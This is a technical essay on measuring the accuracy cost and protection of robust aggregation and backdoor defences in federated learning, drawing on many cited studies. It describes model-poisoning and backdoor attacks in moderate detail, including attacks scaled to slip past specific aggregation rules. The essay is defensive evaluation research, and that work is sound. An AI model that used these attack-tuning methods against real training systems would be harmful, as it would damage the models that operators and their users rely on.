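*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) reports error rates without an attack on several datasets. By default the trimmed mean drops as many values at each end as there are malicious clients in the attacked runs, which is 20% of clients. The defence costs, from figures rounded to whole points, are:

| Dataset and model | Trimmed mean | Median |
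|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1 | 0 |
| MNIST, four digits per client | 2 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 3 | 5 |
| Phone-sensor activity data, logistic regression | 2 | 2 |
| Purchase records, one hidden layer | 4 | 6 |

The trimmed mean now reduces clean accuracy. The most natural explanation is that the server kept trimming when nobody attacked, as a real server would. The median still reduces accuracy more than the trimmed mean on the harder datasets, and the one-point differences on MNIST may be due to rounding.

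In the same study, Krum lowered accuracy on MNIST by 5 points. This was the largest drop of any established rule in the MNIST comparison, but far below the 39.7 points of 2021. Each client had about 600 images instead of 50, and MNIST is an easy dataset. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that MNIST can make methods look as if they generalise better than they do, because its classes are well separated and vary little within themselves. FoolsGold, which treats suspiciously similar updates as the work of attackers, lowered accuracy by 4 points. It makes the opposite mistake to Krum, penalising honest clients for being alike.

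So the ranking roughly holds on small models. Averaging is the most accurate, trimming loses less accuracy than the median on harder data, and Krum is the least accurate. The size of the losses, however, varies between experiments. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that on non-IID CIFAR-10, with each client sending one gradient per round, accuracy with the median, the geometric median and Krum fell almost to the 10% of random guessing, while averaging and the trimmed mean stayed around 80%. The median therefore lost about 70 points, compared with 2.4 in the 2021 table for the same dataset.

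Much of the disagreement comes from how unevenly each experimenter divides the data. Many use a Dirichlet distribution, in which a smaller parameter $\alpha$ makes the shares more uneven. Shejwalkar and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$. *FedRAD* (2021) reports that without attackers, all the rules it compares did about equally well on IID data, but the median and Multi-Krum did significantly worse at $\alpha = 0.1$, while averaging still did well. Multi-Krum's accuracy drop of 0.4 points was measured on moderately uneven data, so it is not a reliable estimate for a federation of specialist clinics.

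The clean accuracy drop also depends on the number of clients. With four clients, as in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), the median averages the two middle values at each position. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end does the same, so the two rules have the same clean accuracy drop. Both use half the values, while Krum uses one of the four clients' updates.

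*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* proposes FoundationFL as a remedy. The server picks the client update furthest from the extremes, adds many copies of it to the real updates, and then applies the trimmed mean or the median. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the activity data and the purchase records, FoundationFL matched plain averaging in seven of eight tests without an attack and lost one point in the other. These results come from the paper that introduced the method, and copying one client's update might not be harmless where clients differ more sharply.

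### Choosing the settings

The clean accuracy drop from the trimmed mean depends directly on $m$, the number of attackers it assumes. With 25 clients, $m = 0$ is plain averaging, $m = 5$ averages the middle 15 values at each position, and $m = 12$ leaves only the median. Raising $m$ by one protects against one more attacker but discards two more values at each position, and when nobody attacks, all the discarded values are honest.

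Overestimating the number of attackers can also hurt performance under attack. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) compares servers that know the true number with servers that assume the maximum. It reports that the trimmed mean and Krum can do poorly against some attacks in this comparison, while its own rule does about equally well in both cases.

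A server can instead estimate the number of malicious clients from the updates. In one version of FoundationFL, it sorts the updates into two clusters each round and treats the smaller one as malicious. One cluster is smaller even when every client is honest, so the server always trims something. Without an attack, this did not visibly reduce accuracy on MNIST, but a cluster of honest clients with rare data would be a harder test. Parsa and colleagues let the server learn the clients' weights and limit how many can be above zero. If the limit is 80 of 100 clients, at least 20 get zero weight in every round, even if all 100 are honest.

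The effect of clipping on clean accuracy depends on how the threshold compares with the length of honest updates. A threshold above nearly all of them does not lower clean accuracy. If the threshold is below all of them, every update is cut to the same length, which mostly slows training and can be offset by a higher server learning rate. The harm is greatest when honest clients send updates of very different lengths. Clients with unusual data often send the longest updates because the global model fits them worst, so clipping reduces their influence. Karimireddy and colleagues set the threshold for centred clipping with one simple formula and did not tune it for each attack, but they note that the right value depends on how much clients differ, which the server does not know.

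Detection thresholds can become stricter during training. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a defence called Balance, in which the server computes a reference update from its own data and accepts client $k$ in round $t$ of $T$ only if

$$\lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_k \rVert \le \phi\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\, \lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rVert .$$

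A larger $\phi$ accepts more clients, and $\kappa$ controls how fast the limit tightens. With $\kappa = 1$, the factor in front of $\lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rVert$ falls to 37% of its starting value by the last round. The reference update also gets shorter as the model approaches its best fit to the server's data. Updates from a client with unusual data do not shrink in the same way, because the best global model is still not the best one for that client's data. The filter is therefore likely to reject more such clients late in training, so a short trial run would underestimate the drop in clean accuracy.

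For all these defences, one value of $U - U_D$ describes only one setting. Four or five values are more useful, measured at settings from lenient to strict on data at least as uneven as the real federation's. These runs require no attack, so they are an easy way to rule out settings that reduce accuracy too much.

### Is the cost a fair insurance premium?

Someone might accept a permanent loss of accuracy as the price of protection against a rare disaster. Whether that is sensible depends on how rare the disaster is. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody attacks a given training run. The expected drop is $p(U - P)$ without a defence and $(1-p)(U - U_D) + p(U - P_D)$ with one. If the defence improves accuracy under attack, so that $P_D > P$, it lowers the expected drop when

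$$p > \frac{U - U_D}{(U - U_D) + (P_D - P)} .$$

In a hypothetical example, an attack lowers an undefended model's accuracy by 30 points. With a strict defence, accuracy drops by 2 points when nobody attacks and by a total of 5 points under attack. With a lenient defence, the drops are 0.2 and 10 points.

| Expected drop (points) | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.30 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
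| Strict defence | 2.03 | 2.15 | 2.60 |
| Lenient defence | 0.30 | 0.69 | 2.16 |

The strict defence is worth using only if attackers target more than 7.4% of runs, while the lenient one is worth using above about 1%. The strict defence becomes the better choice only when attackers target more than about 26% of runs, even though it halves the damage under attack.

Real figures can be even less favourable. When Shejwalkar and colleagues let 0.1% of clients poison their data, plain averaging reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The median reached only 84.2% without an attack, so even if it blocked that attack completely, it would lower accuracy at every value of $p$. Their model-poisoning attack, at a share of clients they consider realistic, reduced plain averaging to 82.9%. A median that blocked this attack completely would break even only if attackers targeted about 65% of runs. Clipping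 did not lower accuracy in their test without an attack, so the case for a defence as insurance is much stronger for clipping than for the median.

A hospital may reasonably give up 2 points of accuracy every year to avoid one year with a useless model, even if this lowers its expected accuracy, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses. This reasoning applies best to damage that nobody would notice in time. If accuracy collapses, an operator with clean validation data can restore an earlier model, so the attack causes a delay instead of a 30-point loss. A loss of 3 points is harder to spot because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues observe, the operator has no reliable benchmark for what the model should have achieved. The probability $p$ may also depend on whether the federation uses a defence, since a federation known to have none is a more attractive target.

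The insurance comparison is weakest on who bears the loss, because when a defence is biased against unusual clients, most of the accuracy loss falls on the same few clients in every run. In the wildlife example, the median protects stations A and B with almost no loss of accuracy, but leaves station C with a model that cannot recognise a lynx. An operator should therefore compare $U$ and $U_D$ class by class, or client by client where possible, before calling the loss fair.

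## Checking that the attack is strong enough

The defence cost is also most of what the clean accuracy drop measures when the attack is weak. If the attackers barely lower the accuracy of an undefended model, $U - P$ is close to zero, and the same attackers will usually do little harm to a defended model. $P_D$ is then close to $U_D$, so

$$U - P_D \approx U - U_D .$$

If the attack is too weak, the experiment measures the defence's side effect on training rather than its protection. The defence that interferes least with training will show the smallest accuracy drop, so a defence that does nothing will score best.

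### How a stronger attack reverses the ranking

In the following invented example, plain averaging and defence X both reach 86% accuracy without an attack, while defence Y reaches 83%.

| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, $P$ | 85.5% | 40% |
| Defence X, $P_D$ | 85.5% | 45% |
| Defence Y, $P_D$ | 83% | 78% |
| Clean accuracy drop, X | 0.5 points | 41 points |
| Clean accuracy drop, Y | 3 points | 8 points |
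| Share recovered, X | 0% | 11% |
| Share recovered, Y | −500% | 83% |

Only Y leaves a usable model under the strong attack, but under the weak attack X looks like the obvious choice because its drop is a sixth of Y's. X might be clipping with a threshold so high that it hardly ever applies. X does exactly as well as plain averaging in the weak test, but readers can see this only if the experimenter reports $P$.

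The share recovered compares each defence with the undefended model, but under the weak attack its denominator is only half a point. Y's −500% means only that the defence lowered accuracy more than the attack did. X's score is no more reliable. If a different random seed had put $P$ at 85.2% and changed nothing else, X would have recovered 38% of the damage instead of none. On a test set the size of CIFAR-10's, the denominator's standard error is as large as the denominator itself.

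Some attacks do more harm under a defence than under plain averaging, so a small $U - P$ does not prove that the defended model is safe. Suppose one of ten clients sends an update that differs from the honest average by 2 units. Plain averaging dilutes this difference to 0.2 units, but if Krum selects that update, the model is off by the full 2 units. A test with a small $U - P$ can therefore expose a bad defence, but it cannot show that a defence protects the model, because the attack does almost no damage without the defence.

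### What makes an attack weak

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that weak tests are common. About 40% of the papers used simple attacks, such as sending random noise, flipping labels or reversing the sign of an update. About 30% relied on MNIST, and about half gave all clients similar data.

To see how much such choices matter, they attacked the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. Their main attack, Stat-Opt, averages the honest updates, takes the opposite sign at every position, and scales the result to get past the aggregation rule. They report that it cost less than 1% on MNIST with federated averaging and up to 50% on CIFAR-10, but they do not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. Elsewhere in the study they give the accuracies themselves for several tests:

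| Dataset | No attack | Stat-Opt | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 96% | 2 |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very uneven data | 86% | 59% | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet model | 70.8% | 42.7% | 28 |

The MNIST loss is 2 points here, so the "less than 1%" figure may be too low. With either figure, a researcher who tested the trimmed mean only on MNIST would think the defence nearly perfect.

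All the models in the table used the trimmed mean, so the figures are $U_D$ and $P_D$. Without $P$, it is hard to tell how much of the attack the defence absorbed and how much the easy dataset did, so Khan and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that MNIST is intrinsically robust. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, tested an attack without a defence. They added fake clients that sent hugely enlarged updates. With fake clients equal to only 1% of the genuine ones, plain averaging on MNIST fell to random guessing, so MNIST does not protect a model by itself. Probably, once any reasonable defence has limited the malicious updates, their remaining influence is too small to confuse a model about well-separated digits. If so, MNIST can show that a defence stops crude attacks, but it is a poor way to rank defences that all do so.

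The choice of attack matters as much as the dataset. On the same unevenly divided Fashion-MNIST data, Khan and colleagues tried a second attack, Dyn-Opt, which starts from the honest average $\bar\Delta$ and sends

$$\Delta' = \bar\Delta + \gamma\,\omega .$$

The direction $\omega$ depends on the data, and in each round the attack searches for the largest $\gamma$ that gets past the aggregation rule. With the same defence, data and share of attackers, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 35 points to 51% with this attack, and by 27 points to 59% with Stat-Opt.

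Cao and Gong found a much larger gap between attacks. They trained a model on purchase records from 1,000 genuine clients, added 100 fake ones, and compared three attacks. In the first, the fake clients send random noise. In the second, they send the reverse of the previous global update. In the third, called MPAF, they pick a useless model $\theta'$ at the start and in every round send

$$\Delta' = \lambda\,(\theta' - \theta^t),$$

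where $\lambda$ is a large number, by default a million. Against the trimmed mean, the noise and reversal attacks lowered accuracy by at most 4%, while MPAF lowered it by 32%.

An enlarged update can harm the trimmed mean, even though the rule throws away extreme values, because it discards values at both ends. Suppose that ten honest clients send 1 through 10 and two fake clients each send a million. With $m = 2$, the server drops both fakes, but it also drops the honest 1 and 2. The remaining values average 6.5, while the honest average is 5.5, so the fakes have shifted the result by 1 despite being dropped. MPAF always pulls towards the same model, so these shifts add up over the rounds, whereas random noise pushes in a different direction each round and its shifts tend to cancel.

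A large undefended drop, $U - P$, shows that an attack can do damage, but not that it is a good test of a particular defence. All three attacks reduced plain averaging to random guessing with 1% fake clients, so $U - P$ was as large as it could be, yet two of them would have made the trimmed mean look excellent.

Similar clients also make an attack weaker. When honest updates are close together, a malicious one has to stay close to them to avoid detection. In Khan and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, Stat-Opt lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 8 points with a Dirichlet parameter of $\alpha = 0.5$ and by 27 points at $\alpha = 0.1$. Without an attack, accuracy was 88% and 86% in the two settings, so the unattacked runs gave almost no sign of this difference. Khan and colleagues also tried a popular scheme that sorts clients into groups, each with extra data from one class. Clients within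 a group still resemble one another, and even at the scheme's most uneven setting the attack lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Both schemes produce "non-IID" data, so readers can tell little from that label about how hard a test is.

Faster training also reduces the damage, as the earlier comparison of FedSGD with federated averaging on MNIST showed. About 40% of the surveyed papers used FedSGD, which probably made their attacks look stronger than they would be against a modern system. An experimenter should use the training method that the operator would use, not a slower one chosen to increase $U - P$. If the attack then does little damage, the experimenter should attribute that to the training method.

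Finally, there may be too few attackers. If a share $M$ of clients is malicious and the server picks $n$ at random from a large federation, the probability that a round contains no attacker is about $(1-M)^n$. With 50 clients per round, that probability is about 1 in 70,000 when 20% of clients are malicious, 61% when 1% are, and 95% when 0.1% are.

An attack may do no damage even when malicious clients take part in training. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts, with about 300,000 users as clients and 50 picked in each of 1,500 rounds. The Stat-Opt attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean 60,000 hacked devices. When fewer than 2% were malicious, plain averaging lost no accuracy. At a share just under 2%, nearly two-thirds of rounds would still include an attacker, so the malicious updates were probably too diluted to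 matter. If a defence were tested with so few attackers, its clean accuracy drop would consist only of the accuracy lost to the defence itself.

### Are realistic attacks weak?

Testing a defence against a weak attack can be reasonable, since real attackers may be weak too. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in a phone network an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of devices, or fully control the updates on at most about 0.01%. They base these limits on surveys of real systems, discussions with experts, and cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent a large network of hacked ones, then avoid security software and keep up with changes to the app.

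With 0.1% of clients compromised, data poisoning reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 83.4% to 81.4% on FEMNIST, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on purchase records. With clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks using realistic shares of compromised clients lowered accuracy by 1 point or less on all three datasets tested. In a much longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy and clipping lost less than 5%.

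If these shares are right, a small drop accurately reflects the threat, but it doesn't show that the defence works. On the purchase records, a defence could recover at most 0.1 points of accuracy lost to data poisoning, so one with a drop of 0.1 points would have done nothing useful. It would be sensible for an operator who faces only that attack to choose the least demanding defence, or none.

The evidence on model poisoning is less reassuring. The attack by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy to 73.4% on FEMNIST and 76.4% on the purchase records. The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Shejwalkar and colleagues start from 82.3% accuracy and report losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, which reverses which attack does more damage.

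They also score each model at its best round, which may hide the damage from an attack. They note that plain averaging stops learning as soon as the server picks a single model-poisoning client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, that happens about once every 200 rounds. The 73.4% may therefore be the accuracy the model had reached before the server first picked a malicious client, and the final model could be far worse. Cao and Gong similarly object that one malicious client picked near the end of training can do substantial damage, and that security is about the worst case even if it is improbable.

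Cao and Gong's larger objection is that an attacker need not hack any phones. Free software can imitate many Android devices on one computer, so fake clients are much cheaper than stolen ones and the realistic share of malicious clients may be much higher. Shejwalkar and colleagues had excluded this case by assumption. In their view, a company whose attackers can run millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it uses federated learning at all. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well a server can distinguish a real phone from an imitation, which accuracy experiments cannot measure. It also depends on scale, since fake clients equal to 1% of the federation number ten in Cao and Gong's simulation but would number ten million for an app with a billion users.

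More recently, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree with those who think the danger is exaggerated. They object to tests in which attackers see honest clients' updates before sending their own, because an attacker who waits for the slowest honest client may miss the deadline for the round. They also object to tests in which attackers take part in every round. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of placing four or more in a round. When they picked clients at random and gave them uneven data, computing power and connections, attacks became less consistent and depended more on the dataset.

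This supports the general claim that idealised tests overstate risk, but it is only weak evidence about accuracy drops, because the results they present are for backdoor attacks on plain averaging. They also let their realistic attacker control quite a large share of clients, from 1% to 10%. That is at least ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning, and at least a hundred times the share for model poisoning. "Realistic" is not yet a standard setting, so a paper that uses the word should state the share of malicious clients it assumes.

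### Attackers who want only a small loss

Some attackers may keep the damage small on purpose. A company that wants to weaken a competitor's product gains little by destroying the model, since the competitor would notice and retrain it. A loss of a few points of accuracy could go undetected for years. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) design such an attack in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attacker chooses a target, such as a 10% reduction in accuracy, and prepares a reference model that performs that badly, for instance by stopping its training early. The malicious clients then steer the global model towards the reference at a speed the attacker also chooses. Pan and colleagues report that the attack reaches its target accurately, and argue that a 2023 attack with the same aim could not guarantee the result.

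For such an attack, a small $U - P$ counts as success. The experimenter should state the attacker's target in advance and check that the attack reaches it on the undefended model. If the target is a loss of 3 points and $U - P$ is 3 points, the attack works, and a defence can recover up to 3 points.

Measuring a recovery that small takes more runs. In the earlier example, five seeds gave a 95% interval of ±1.3 points around the mean. Narrowing it to ±0.5 points would take about 20 seeds. With three seeds, the interval would be wider than the effect of the attack, so an experimenter could easily report that a successful attack had failed.

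### Checks to make before trusting a small drop

The easiest check is to report $U - P$ before any result for a defence, with its uncertainty, and to list plain averaging in the results table as if it were one of the defences. If it comes near the top, the attack was too weak to rank the others. (This check is for untargeted attacks, since backdoor attacks spare clean accuracy by design.)

How large $U - P$ needs to be depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Two defences that recover 80% and 90% of the damage differ by a tenth of $U - P$. If the attack removes 46 points of accuracy, that difference is 4.6 points, which a few seeds would be enough to show clearly. If the attack removes half a point, the difference is 0.05 points, which no practical number of runs would detect.

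If $U - P$ is too small, the experimenter should find out why by changing one thing at a time: a harder dataset, more uneven clients, a better attack, or more attackers. The experimenter should also plot $P$ and $P_D$ against the share of attackers, from the share that the operator considers realistic to one beyond what the defence is claimed to tolerate. A defence might hold at 10% and fail at 12%, which would make it a worse choice than its drop at 10% suggests. The defence's settings should be the same at every point on the curve and in the unattacked runs. Cao and Gong gave the trimmed mean the exact number of fake clients, and MPAF's damage on the purchase records still rose from 32% to 49% as the fake clients rose from 10% to 25% of the genuine ones.

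The experimenter also needs to search for the most damaging size of malicious update, which is often not the largest. Against plain averaging, a bigger update does more harm. But many defences discard very large updates, and very small ones have little effect, so the most damaging size lies in between. An experimenter who tunes the attack on plain averaging and reuses it on every defence will therefore make most defences look too good.

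Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a general way to adapt an attack. The malicious client first trains the global model backwards, adjusting its parameters to increase the error on ordinary data, which gives a harmful update $\Delta'$. It then tries different scaling factors $\gamma$ and keeps the one that moves the defence's output furthest from the honest average:

$$\max_{\gamma}\ \bigl\lVert \bar\Delta - A(\gamma\Delta', \dots, \gamma\Delta', \Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n'}) \bigr\rVert .$$

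Here $A$ is the aggregation rule under test, and $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n'}$ are honest updates that the attacker knows or can imitate with data from the clients it controls. To attack a different defence, the experimenter replaces $A$ and repeats the search. The method maximises the movement in one round, but movements in different rounds may cancel, so it is sensible to also try an attack with a fixed long-term target, such as MPAF.

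Adapted attacks are worth the effort because defences have a poor record against them. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) report that several newer defences withstood earlier attacks but failed against new ones. They designed attacks for some of these defences, including centred clipping. A tailored attack on FLDetector was hard to formulate because the defence relies on past updates, so they used a general attack, which also worked. Khan and colleagues did tailor an attack to FLDetector, and as described earlier, it made the defence misjudge clients. A defence's inventor is well placed to design such an attack but has little reason to make it strong, so results from an independent group deserve more weight.

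With several attacks in hand, the headline result should be the worst one,

$$U - \min_a P_D(a),$$

where $a$ runs over the attacks. An average hides failures. Suppose that one defence has drops of 1, 1, 1 and 37 points under four attacks, while another has a drop of 10 under each. Both average 10 points, but an attacker who can choose will use the fourth attack, and the first defence then loses 37.

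The worst of many noisy results will look slightly too bad by chance. If ten attacks were equally strong and the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest accuracy would on average be about 1.5 points below the true value. Repeating the worst attack with new seeds removes this bias. A more serious error is underestimating the drop, which can happen because the formula covers only the attacks that somebody tried, and a stronger attack may cause a larger drop.

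Experimenters don't need to settle the dispute over realistic attackers first. They can report the worst drop at both the share the operator expects and a much higher share, each beside its own $U - P$. The results at the expected share help an operator decide whether to use a defence, and those at the higher share help in choosing which one.

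## Testing against backdoor attacks

A successful backdoor hardly lowers clean accuracy, because the attacker wants the model to behave normally until a trigger appears. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) trained undefended models on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 87.56% without an attack and 87.55% with one, a difference of one image in a test set of 10,000. The attacked model still gave the attacker's label to 85.5% of the images with the trigger.

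$U - P$ is therefore close to zero, as it is with a weak untargeted attack, so the clean accuracy drop again measures little except the defence cost. Measuring how well the defence protects the model requires the attack success rate.

### Which inputs count

Let $D$ be the clean test set, $y^*$ the attacker's label, $x^+$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $f$ the global model. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\bigl|\{(x,y) \in D : y \ne y^*,\ f(x^+) = y^*\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{(x,y) \in D : y \ne y^*\}\bigr|}.$$

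The condition $y \ne y^*$ excludes inputs that belong to the attacker's class, because a model that gives them that label is correct. *BadFU* (2025) and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) both exclude them. Ben Ghali and colleagues and *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) do not state this exclusion. The latter treats about 10% as the floor for ten classes.

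Excluding test inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class matters most when the attack success rate is low. Suppose a model with no backdoor is unaffected by the trigger, is 90% accurate on ten equally common classes, and spreads its errors evenly. Its attack success rate is 1.1% with those inputs excluded and 10% with them included.

Some attacks target a single class. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a trigger makes the model label planes as horses but is not meant to affect other images. The success rate of such an attack should be measured only on planes. If an experimenter added the trigger to images from all nine classes other than horse, an attack that fooled the model on every plane would score only about 11%.

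In a distributed backdoor, each malicious client plants one fragment of the trigger. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* tests such backdoors with the whole trigger assembled. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) computes the rate for each true class and averages those rates, so that classes much more common than others don't dominate the result.

A low attack success rate doesn't mean that the model classifies trigger images correctly, because it may give them some other wrong label. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* therefore also reports accuracy on trigger images against their true labels, and calls it "backdoor accuracy". *STAIN-FL* (2026), which attacks models that detect anomalies in video, uses the same term for the share of trigger videos that fool the model, so a higher value there means a more successful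 attack.

The experimenter should also measure the attack success rate on an unpoisoned model. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, includes an attack called IBA that optimises its trigger against the current global model. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of test images before the attackers had poisoned anything. A defence that only keeps poison out of training cannot be expected to bring that rate near zero.

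### The DROP study

Syros and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 50 clients so that each had similar data, made 20% of the clients malicious, and picked half of all clients at random each round. Each malicious client poisoned 1.25% of its data, or about a dozen images if every client had an equal share.

Syros and colleagues varied the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, and kept ten configurations in which the undefended model stayed above 80% accuracy and the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time. Accuracy in these ten ranged from 83.0% to 89.0%, and attack success from 85.6% to 96.5%. Selecting configurations where the attack succeeds makes sense for testing defences, which calls for a strong attack, but it means these figures don't show how often backdoors succeed in general.

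They then compared seven existing defences with two of their own in one of the ten configurations. Three of the seven are new here:

- FLAME clusters the updates to filter out suspicious ones and clips the rest.
- FLARE compares what clients' models compute in their second-to-last layer, and gives less weight to those that differ.
- FLIP makes clients train against reconstructed triggers and lets the model refuse inputs it is unsure about.

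DROP, the paper's own defence, clusters the updates and penalises clients whose updates keep landing in the suspicious cluster. Every five rounds it also replaces the global model with a copy trained on synthetic images to imitate the average output of the accepted clients' models. DROPlet is the same defence without the copying.

To measure each defence's own cost, Syros and colleagues trained with the defence on and no attackers, which gives $U_D$.

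| Defence | Defence cost (points) | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy drop (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.55% | 0.0 | 85.5% |
| FLTrust | −0.1 | 87.93% | −0.4 | 90.4% |
| DROPlet | 0.2 | 87.49% | 0.1 | 91.3% |
| Median | 0.5 | 87.48% | 0.1 | 95.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.9 | 85.96% | 1.6 | 86.0% |
| FLARE | 2.3 | 85.06% | 2.5 | 92.5% |
| FLAME | 2.4 | 84.86% | 2.7 | 88.7% |
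| FoolsGold | 4.0 | 83.85% | 3.7 | 83.0% |
| FLIP | 6.3 | 83.09% | 4.5 | 53.4% |
| DROP | 11.5 | 76.05% | 11.5 | 1.3% |

Ranking the defences by clean accuracy drop would put FLTrust first and DROP last, although DROP is the only one that stopped the attack. The drop is close to the defence cost in almost every row. FLIP is the main exception, and its accuracy is hard to interpret because, as Syros and colleagues note, the score leaves out clean images that it wrongly refuses. A model that refuses a tenth of the test images and gets 83% of the rest right has correctly classified only about 75% of the full test set.

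Differences of a few percentage points between the failing defences mean little, because Syros and colleagues report an attack success rate of 93.9% in one place and 85.5% in another for what appears to be the same undefended configuration.

DROPlet loses little accuracy, so the copying accounts for about 11 of the 11.5 points that DROP loses. The loss also depends on how clients train. Across the ten configurations, DROP kept attack success between 0.7% and 5.5%, but its accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower than the undefended model's under the same attack.

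Poisoning more data made the attack easier to stop. When malicious clients poisoned 5% of their data instead of 1.25%, attack success fell to 3.5% against FLARE and 0.9% against DROPlet, while it rose to 98.4% with no defence. The hardest attack for a filter to stop may therefore be the one that poisons the least data while still working on an undefended model.

DROP's protection did not extend to clients whose data differed from one another. When CIFAR-10 was divided unevenly among clients, the attack succeeded 81% to 93% of the time, and DROP's accuracy was still 14 to 17 points below the undefended model's. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, DROP cut attack success to about 1% with no measurable loss of accuracy when clients had similar data. These results come from DROP's inventors, so an independent test would be useful.

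### When clean accuracy collapses

A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the model. In one of Syros and colleagues' tests on uneven CIFAR-10 data, the attack never succeeded against FLAME, but the model's clean accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing.

A high attack success rate can be misleading too. In their backdoor tests, Chen and colleagues averaged the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, a distributed backdoor reached high success at one of the poison ratios they tried, but accuracy on ordinary records also collapsed at that ratio, so an operator would probably notice the attack.

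A model that gives every input the attacker's label has an attack success rate of 100% even though the trigger has no effect, so a high rate may not be due to a backdoor. An experimenter can check for this by running the same test inputs without the trigger and counting how many still get the attacker's label.

In this case the clean accuracy drop measures the attacker's failure to stay hidden. *STAIN-FL* calls an attack stealthy if average accuracy falls by less than 5% from its level in the five rounds before the attack. This threshold is above the 2–3% by which accuracy fluctuates anyway when clients hold different data. The drop is measured against the same model before the attack, not against a separate unattacked run.

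Chen and colleagues consider an attack more worrying if it combines high success with little loss of accuracy. Their example is an edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, on the hospital records in Texas100. They also report how much the success rate varies between rounds, because the final round can coincide with a brief peak. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues report that a fixed trigger used against a defence called RLR succeeded only 11.3% of the time on average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but its highest rate in any round was 100%.

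### Plotting the two measures

A scatter plot shows both measures most clearly, with the clean accuracy drop on the horizontal axis and the attack success rate on the vertical. The best defences are at the bottom left. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for models trained in one place, similarly plots clean accuracy against attack success, with one mark for each pair of attack and defence. The plot should also include the undefended model, and both coordinates of each mark should come from the same model, averaged over the same rounds.

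One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. No operator who cares only about these two measures should choose a dominated defence. Dao and colleagues' results on FEMNIST, where each client is one writer and 10% of clients are malicious, can be used to compare defences in this way. RLR sets the server's learning rate separately for each parameter and reverses its sign where too few clients agree on the direction of change.

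| Aggregation rule | Accuracy, no attack | Success, fixed trigger | Success, edge-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 74.8% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
| Clipping | 73.3% | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 85.6% | 93.0% |
| Geometric median | 68.9% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 0.2% | 96.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 54.1% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
| RLR | 27.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 98.3% | 95.0% |

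Against the fixed trigger, Krum dominates RLR, because both nearly eliminate the attack and Krum is 40 points more accurate. Krum also dominates the coordinate-wise median. Plain averaging dominates the other four rules, so the choice is between plain averaging and Krum.

Under the edge-case attack, however, Krum is worse than plain averaging on both measures, and only RLR stops the attack. Anyone claiming that one defence dominates another therefore has to name the attack or show that the claim holds for all the attacks tested. The tests also have to cover a wide range of attacks. Clipping looks useless against the attacks in the table, but it cut attackers' success from 87.6% to 0.5% when they instead sent hugely enlarged updates in a single round.

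A distributed backdoor in the same benchmark was too weak to test any defence on FEMNIST. It succeeded only 0.2% of the time against plain averaging, so every defence looked perfect. Dao and colleagues attribute the low success rate to picking attackers at random, which means the fragments of the trigger rarely arrive together.

The accuracies and success rates in the table come from different runs. Dao and colleagues measured accuracy on models trained from scratch with the defence and no attackers. To measure attack success, they started with a model that had converged under plain averaging, trained it for a while with the defence, and then began the attack. The accuracy column is a good measure of $U_D$, but the model on which RLR stopped the attacks may have had an accuracy above 27.9%.

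### Putting a price on attack success

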